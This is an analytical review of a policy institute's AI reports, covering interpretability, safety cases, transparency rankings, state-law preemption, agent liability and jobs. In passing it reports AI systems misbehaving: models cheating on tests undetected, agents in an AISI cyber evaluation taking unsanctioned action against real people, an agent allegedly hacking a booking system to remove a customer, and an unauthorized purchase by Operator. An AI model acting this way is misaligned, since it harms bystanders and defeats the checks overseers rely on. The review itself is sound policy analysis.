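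ARI then gets the field's best-known example slightly wrong. It writes that adding the vectors for "king" and "woman" gives something very close to "queen", but the standard version also subtracts "man". Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for gender, with 1 for male and −1 for female:

king = (1, 1), man = (0, 1), woman = (0, −1), queen = (1, −1)

king − man + woman = (1, −1), which is queen

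king + woman = (1, 0), which is royal but neither male nor female

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the match is only approximate. The mistake doesn't affect ARI's conclusion that models often encode relationships such as gender as directions.

The guide divides research methods into two groups. One, mechanistic interpretability, which ARI calls "precise yet impractical", looks for the specific parts of a model that cause a behavior. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's mixed internal activity into simpler features. Researchers label each feature by looking at which texts activate it. Anthropic found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across different wordings and languages. When researchers boosted it, the model began talking about the bridge regardless of the prompt. This showed that the feature could change the model's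 output, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

ARI cautions that the bridge is an outlier. It also describes a feature that researchers had labeled, as their best guess, a detector of words that begin with S. The feature responded to "stream" and "store" but very often missed "short".

ARI calls representation interpretability "practical yet imprecise." Researchers using this method compare a model's internal states when it processes contrasting texts. If one text is sarcastic and the other sincere, the difference between those states gives a rough vector for sarcasm. Researchers can strengthen or weaken that vector to change how the model writes. But a vector may include other traits as well, so suppressing toxicity might also suppress justified confrontation.

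These methods overlap more than ARI's labels suggest. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds are also directions in the vector space, and boosting the bridge feature is a form of steering, which ARI treats as the strength of the representation methods. The trouble with "short" shows that mechanistic results can be imprecise too. ARI also presents Google DeepMind's decision to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic continued, as part of a battle between the two approaches, although a lab can give up on one tool without switching to the other approach.

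ARI writes that researchers are limited to applying a concept vector to one token at a time, which is doubtful because they often apply one at every position in a text. The main lesson for a congressional aide is still sound: no current method fully explains a frontier model, so evaluators have to combine several kinds of evidence.

### Safety cases

ARI's *After Mythos*, from April 2026, uses a news story to introduce an idea from engineering. Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos could find serious flaws, some of them decades old, in major software. Anthropic chose not to release the model and worked with companies such as Microsoft and Google to fix the flaws. ARI praises this decision but points out that little would compel the next developer to do the same.

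ARI explains technical risk through the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Aviation and energy companies have long had to make such arguments. A diagram breaks the safety case into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

ARI gives no example, so the idea remains rather abstract. Suppose a company wants to release a model with strong hacking skills. It might claim that ordinary users can't get the model to attack a hospital, and cite as evidence that outside testers tried for a month and failed. One assumption would be that nobody can steal the model and remove its safeguards. A system card could contain the same test results, but a safety case must also explain why they are enough. A reviewer could object to the release because the company's security is weak, even if the model passed every test.

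ARI admits that safety cases can't stop dangerous capabilities from spreading in ways that bypass the developer, such as through published research.

Its prediction that rivals would soon catch up was right. By April 30, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 was already generally available, as Willison (2026) noted. ARI's description of Mythos as a "step-change" also has some support. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, though AISI was unsure whether they marked the start of a faster one.

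A second diagram is less accurate. It lists "No pre-deployment oversight" as a feature of the current system, but OpenAI had given the US and UK institutes early access to o3 a year earlier. Such testing was voluntary, and the article's text more accurately describes the current system as voluntary and controlled by developers.

The same text, *After Mythos*, ran as sponsored content in *Government Executive*, a trade publication for federal managers. The byline there is Haykel, identified as acting policy director, and a notice explains that the outlet's editorial staff did not write the piece. Because ARI sponsored it, its appearance there is not a sign of press interest. The placement suggests that ARI wanted to reach officials who run agencies as well as congressional aides. The text suits such readers because it deals mostly with who should decide on a release and hardly at all with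 how Mythos works. However, it does not explain terms such as "zero-day vulnerabilities" (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about).

### A fictional company

ARI's blueprint is harder to illustrate because no company has ever operated under it, so ARI explains it through fiction, in the Unicorn AI story by Morgan Plummer, its vice president of policy design and delivery. The story opens with the real attack on Hugging Face, and each episode shows how one part of the blueprint would work.

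The fiction is most useful for small details that a policy paper would probably leave out. For example, the federal examiners who work at Unicorn would notice if an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly took two, and would know to ask why. When federal testers disagree with the company about a model's hacking ability, the lead examiner sends a letter and Unicorn has seven days to respond. These details show more clearly than the blueprint does that most regulation would consist of routine correspondence.

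Plummer calls the story illustrative, not predictive. *AI 2027*, a scenario cited in ARI's reward hacking article, aimed instead for predictive accuracy. A story can also test a plan by showing where it might fail, but Plummer makes things easy for the regulator. It has enough qualified staff, its testers are right, and the company gives in without going to court.

The testing also goes smoothly. Federal specialists examine a version of the model without its safeguards, inside an isolated environment. Real tests can go worse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations after the institute had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

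Plummer also misuses the term "double-blind test". In the story, Unicorn and the examiners separately estimate how much of the company's research is automated. Comparing the two estimates is a sensible check, but it isn't double-blind, which would mean that neither the participants nor the researchers in a trial know who is getting which treatment.

### Do the recommendations follow from the explanations?

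If models can cheat on tests without anyone noticing, it makes sense for CAISI to design better tests and for outside auditors to look for cheating. Reports of safety incidents would also help, especially since ARI wants them to include how the company detected the failure. And if no interpretability method works well enough yet, there is a good case for public research on several of them.

Other recommendations look more like ARI's standing priorities. The interpretability guide's four recommendations have headings (government expertise, public research, transparency and financial incentives) that all appear among the seven in the reward hacking article. Whistleblower protection, another of the seven, is on ARI's general list of positions and would be just as relevant to almost any other danger at an AI company. The tax credits come from an article ARI published in March 2025, almost three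 months before the reward hacking article.

The bank example has the weakest connection to the recommendations. Its danger comes from many institutions relying on the same system, but ARI proposes no measures for bank regulators and no limit on this reliance. Audits might catch the faulty model, but the banks would still all depend on its replacement.

The interpretability guide also proposes tax credits or preference in government purchasing for models that developers can show they understand. ARI says nobody can yet do this reliably for a frontier model. Companies would have a reason to produce explanations that pass the test for the credit, whether or not those explanations are true. ARI described much the same problem in its article on reward hacking.

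*After Mythos* matches its remedy to the problem most closely, because a safety case would force a developer to justify the kind of decision that Anthropic made alone. But ARI has not emphasized safety cases consistently. In April it wanted them to be a "core component" of frontier governance, yet in Plummer's story four months later, Unicorn never has to write one.

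## How strong is the evidence in ARI's reports, and who has cited them?

ARI's reports are strongest when they analyze the text of a bill or compare policy options, because readers can check the reasoning. They are weaker when they rely on data. The transparency ranking covers too few companies to support its broader conclusions, and the paper on state AI laws suggests a causal effect that its data can't show. The only confirmed press coverage is one news article and one short notice with ARI's press release attached.

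### The transparency ranking

According to MacKenzie's *New Research Ranks AI Models by Transparency*, ARI ranked seven models on disclosure in January 2025, using 21 metrics in four areas: user-facing documentation, risk and safety, technical transparency, and evaluation and impact. Meta's Llama 3.2 came first with 88.9 points out of 100, and xAI's Grok-2 came last with 19.4. ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* (2025), a Policy Byte about the results, also gives scores of 62.5 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 44.7 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

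Neither summary explains how the metrics are combined into a total; ARI refers readers to the full paper for its method. The totals don't fit a scale of 21 equally weighted metrics with full, half or no credit for each. On that scale, 18.5 points would give a score of 88.1 and 19 points would give 90.5, so no model could score 88.9. Either some metrics counted for more than others or credit was given in steps smaller than half a point.

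The weights could change a score by a few points. ARI gave Gemini 2 out of 4 for technical transparency. If that area made up four of 21 equally weighted metrics, Gemini lost 9.5 points out of 100 there. If each of the four areas counted for a quarter of the total, it lost 12.5. The gaps between the four scores above are much larger than this three-point difference, so the weights probably don't affect their order.

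The sample is a bigger problem. The seven models came from only five companies, according to Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*. ARI concludes that established companies are more transparent than startups, but Meta and Google are the only established companies in the ranking. Meta's Llama is also the only open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Its high score might be due to Meta's resources, the open release or something else about Meta. Without Llama, the conclusion depends entirely on Google. ARI admits that it can't be sure of the explanation "with only seven data points".

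ARI has better evidence for "documentation drift", its term for companies updating a model without updating what they publish about it. Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with much better benchmark scores but no details of what had changed. It also kept the old name, so many developers started calling the new version Claude 3.6. This one clear case shows that documentation drift happens, but not how often.

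ARI's scores are now out of date because newer models have replaced the ones it ranked. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) provide a later and more thorough comparison in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, published each indicator's definition, and discussed the scoring with the companies. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

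Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) matches ARI's findings on two points. xAI again did badly, tying with Midjourney for last place with a score of 14, and technical details were still scarce. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Meta, however, fell from 60 points in 2024 to 31. Stanford University (2025) notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. Stricter indicators may explain some of the fall, and Stanford's scores aren't directly comparable with ARI's 88.9. But Stanford's ranking doesn't fit ARI's conclusion about established companies. Of the six companies the index has scored every year, the startups AI21 Labs and Anthropic now rank first and second, while Meta is last.

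Stanford also found that open-weight developers can differ widely, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 81 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30. ARI couldn't have found this difference with only one open model.

### Which state laws would a moratorium have voided?

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a legal analysis ARI published in June 2025, assessed what the proposed ten-year moratorium would do to 16 existing state laws. The House version would have barred states from enforcing rules "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Senate version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that enforced such rules. Both made exceptions for laws that mainly help people adopt AI and for general laws that happen to cover it.

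Haykel compared each state law with this wording and rated how likely the moratorium was to void it.

| Rating | Laws | Examples | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 6 | Colorado AI Act; Illinois limits on AI in hiring | The law regulates AI directly |
| Possible | 8 | Texas data privacy law; New York limits on addictive feeds for children | The moratorium's definitions may be broad enough to cover it |
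| Unlikely | 2 | California and New Hampshire rules for state agencies | The law doesn't appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce |

The ratings are useful because Haykel gives a reason for each and often the best argument against it. For example, he thinks the moratorium might void Tennessee's law restricting AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness, but notes that the state could argue it had only closed a loophole in its older intellectual property law. He also concedes that a single national rule could spare small companies high compliance costs.

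Haykel chose the 16 laws as case studies, so the table can't show what share of all state AI laws was at risk. He gives no probabilities for "likely" or "possible". "Voided" fits the House version better than the Senate's, because the Senate version would have let a state keep its laws if it gave up the money.

Congress never enacted the moratorium, so no court tested these predictions. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had failed by April 2026. The Trump administration was still pursuing preemption, through an executive order in December 2025 and a policy framework in March 2026. ARI's own blueprint would let states pass laws stricter than the federal minimum.

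### Do state AI laws make people use AI more?

While the moratorium was still before Congress, ARI also published a short statistical paper, *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025). Of these reports, it has the weakest evidence for its main claim. Nonnecke compared the number of AI laws in effect in each state, taken from a tracker run by the law firm Orrick, with how often people there searched Google for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The search figures came from Google Trends, which measures a topic's share of all searches in a state and sets the highest state at 100.

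States with more AI laws tended to have more searches for AI chatbots. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude. A correlation of 0.42 means that differences in the number of laws statistically account for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation between states in ChatGPT searches. With 50 states, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.16 to 0.63, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Gemini and Claude results add less evidence than they seem to, because they use the same states and law counts.

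Nonnecke concludes that state laws do not hinder interest in AI and "may help drive it". But legislatures could instead be passing AI laws because many residents already use AI. Better digital infrastructure or a more active technology sector, which Nonnecke mentions as possible explanations, could also produce the correlation by encouraging both, even if the laws had no effect. The paper describes no attempt to control for these factors and doesn't look at changes over time.

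Even the claim that laws don't hinder interest does not follow. Suppose a state with a large technology industry would score 80 for search interest without AI laws but scores 70 with them, while a state with neither the industry nor the laws scores 50. The laws reduced interest in the first state by 10 points, yet it still scores higher than the second.

A better study would measure searches before and after a law took effect and compare the change with the change in similar states that passed no such law. It would also have to separate strict laws from mild ones, since a simple count treats them all alike.

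Nonnecke also presents the findings as evidence against the idea that regulation suppresses innovation, but searches for three products available nationwide can't show whether a state's laws discouraged anyone from developing a new one. The paper does provide evidence against the cruder prediction that people in states with many AI laws would be less interested in AI than people elsewhere.

### Who should pay when an AI agent causes harm?

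ARI's August 2025 report on AI agents, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), makes a more modest claim and supports it better. AI agents are systems that pursue goals with little supervision, for example by shopping on a user's behalf. The report compares three ways of dealing with the harm they cause: ordinary liability, immunity in return for safeguards, and no-fault compensation.

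Under ordinary liability, the victim sues and usually has to show that the defendant caused the harm, and often that the defendant could have foreseen it. This is hard when one company developed the model, another built a product with it and a user gave the instructions. Courts also lack a settled standard of reasonable care for AI developers.

Haykel adds a problem that he thinks people have overlooked, which is that states have different rules for victims who are partly at fault. Suppose an agent wastes $10,000 of a user's money, and a court finds the user half to blame for giving it access to a bank account. In 35 states the user could recover $5,000. In ten others the user would get nothing, because those states bar claims by anyone at least 50% at fault. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia are stricter still and bar a victim who is even 1% at fault.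 If the court raised the user's share to 55%, only 12 states would allow any recovery, and the user would get $4,500 there. (South Dakota has a rule of its own.)

Haykel suggests that legislatures could help victims by presuming a developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practices. The developer could then try to prove that it was not liable.

Immunity would reward developers for taking precautions. A California bill, SB 813, would give developers a defense against some lawsuits if a private organization certified them. The federal RISE Act would protect developers who publish detailed documentation from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use their systems. Haykel objects that certifiers might compete by being lenient, that audits could be out of date within weeks or months, and that the riskiest developers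 might not take part. He suggests weaker protection, such as a cap on damages, or immunity only from claims by customers who chose to use the agent.

The no-fault option is a fund that pays victims without deciding who was to blame. Haykel's examples include the federal vaccine injury program, which has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s. But nobody has enough data on agent failures to set the contributions. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for their rivals' mistakes. Developers who join may become less careful, since the fund covers the damage. Haykel proposes starting small, perhaps with unauthorized transactions by financial agents.

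Haykel doesn't favor any of the three and recommends more work on combining them, which is reasonable given how little evidence there was. Only one of the five incidents he describes involved an agent carrying out a task for its user, when OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. The other four involved chatbots or a voice assistant that gave false or dangerous information or, in one case, agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. They show that such failures happen, but not how common or harmful they are.

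Haykel also leaves out catastrophic harm, as he explains in a footnote, so the report is of limited use for the dangers that ARI's blueprint addresses. He thanks several people outside ARI for comments, including Gabriel Weil, whose work on AI liability he cites. The legal analysis therefore had some outside review, though not formal peer review.

A year later, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described a better example. An Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer had not chosen to use the agent, so could still sue under the version of immunity that covers only claims by the agent's users.

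### Jobs and gene synthesis

In *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, Robusto (2025) tries to explain why AI developers expected much more disruption to jobs than most economists did. He points to "plasticity", meaning how easily people can adapt a technology to new tasks. Economists often expect automation to create new kinds of work, but AI might learn to do that work too. The mechanism is plausible, but Robusto doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. He also compares how long technologies took to spread, giving generative AI about five years and the internet about 12, though he admits the starting dates are open to dispute.

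Robusto wrote in the report that plasticity could partly explain the disagreement, but the headline of ARI's press release, MacKenzie's *Economists Underestimate AI's Workforce Disruption*, presented the economists' error as fact. The disagreement has since narrowed. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* describes a survey in which economists and AI industry insiders had fairly similar expectations and both considered the future uncertain.

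Robusto favors retraining, better unemployment insurance, vocational education and tax-advantaged savings accounts for learning. He concedes that all four assume AI will have only limited effects, so they don't match the scenario that worries him most. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) makes a stronger argument for preparing now, one that doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will destroy jobs, gradually change them or create new ones.

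ARI's two reports on gene synthesis cover how companies that make DNA to order should screen orders for dangerous sequences. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) proposed that third parties test the screening, because the Biden administration had let companies vouch for themselves. In *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Hovde, Weathers and Franz argue for mandatory screening and cite an estimate that it yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The estimate comes from an analysis focused on the UK, and they simply expect the US result to be broadly similar.

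### Who has used the reports?

The best evidence of influence would be a report's appearance in an official congressional record, or a citation by a member of Congress or a witness. Press coverage of a report is weaker evidence, and a quotation from Carson in a news story may be unrelated to ARI's research.

Tech Brew covered the transparency ranking itself, interviewing Robusto and explaining documentation drift, but it gave none of the scores and quoted no outside expert. The regulatory news service MLex published *Report compares approaches for US AI agent policy* (2025) on the day ARI released the agents report. MLex labeled the piece an "Official Statement" and attached ARI's press release to a short summary, so it is a notice rather than independent reporting.

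| Type of use | Confirmed examples |
|---|---|
| In a congressional record or on a committee's website | The 2024 letter on the AI Safety Institute, on the Senate Commerce Committee's site; no research report |
| Cited by a member of Congress or a witness | None |
| Covered by the press as a publication | Transparency ranking (Tech Brew); agents report (MLex) |
| Quotation from Carson only | His criticism of preemption, in ArcaMax |

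Some other appearances of ARI's work don't count as outside use. ARI paid for *After Mythos* to run in *Government Executive*. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published *Competitive Compliance* on its site, but one of the paper's authors was a fellow there. ARI's reports also cite one another. For example, Haykel's report on agents refers readers to Robusto's on labor.

There is a stronger case that the Stanford index has influenced policy. Wan and colleagues report that its 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act.

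It is unknown whether Congress has cited ARI's research reports. Citations may be deep in witnesses' written testimony or in the footnotes of members' letters, and finding out would take a systematic search of those documents. Staff can also use a report without citing it.
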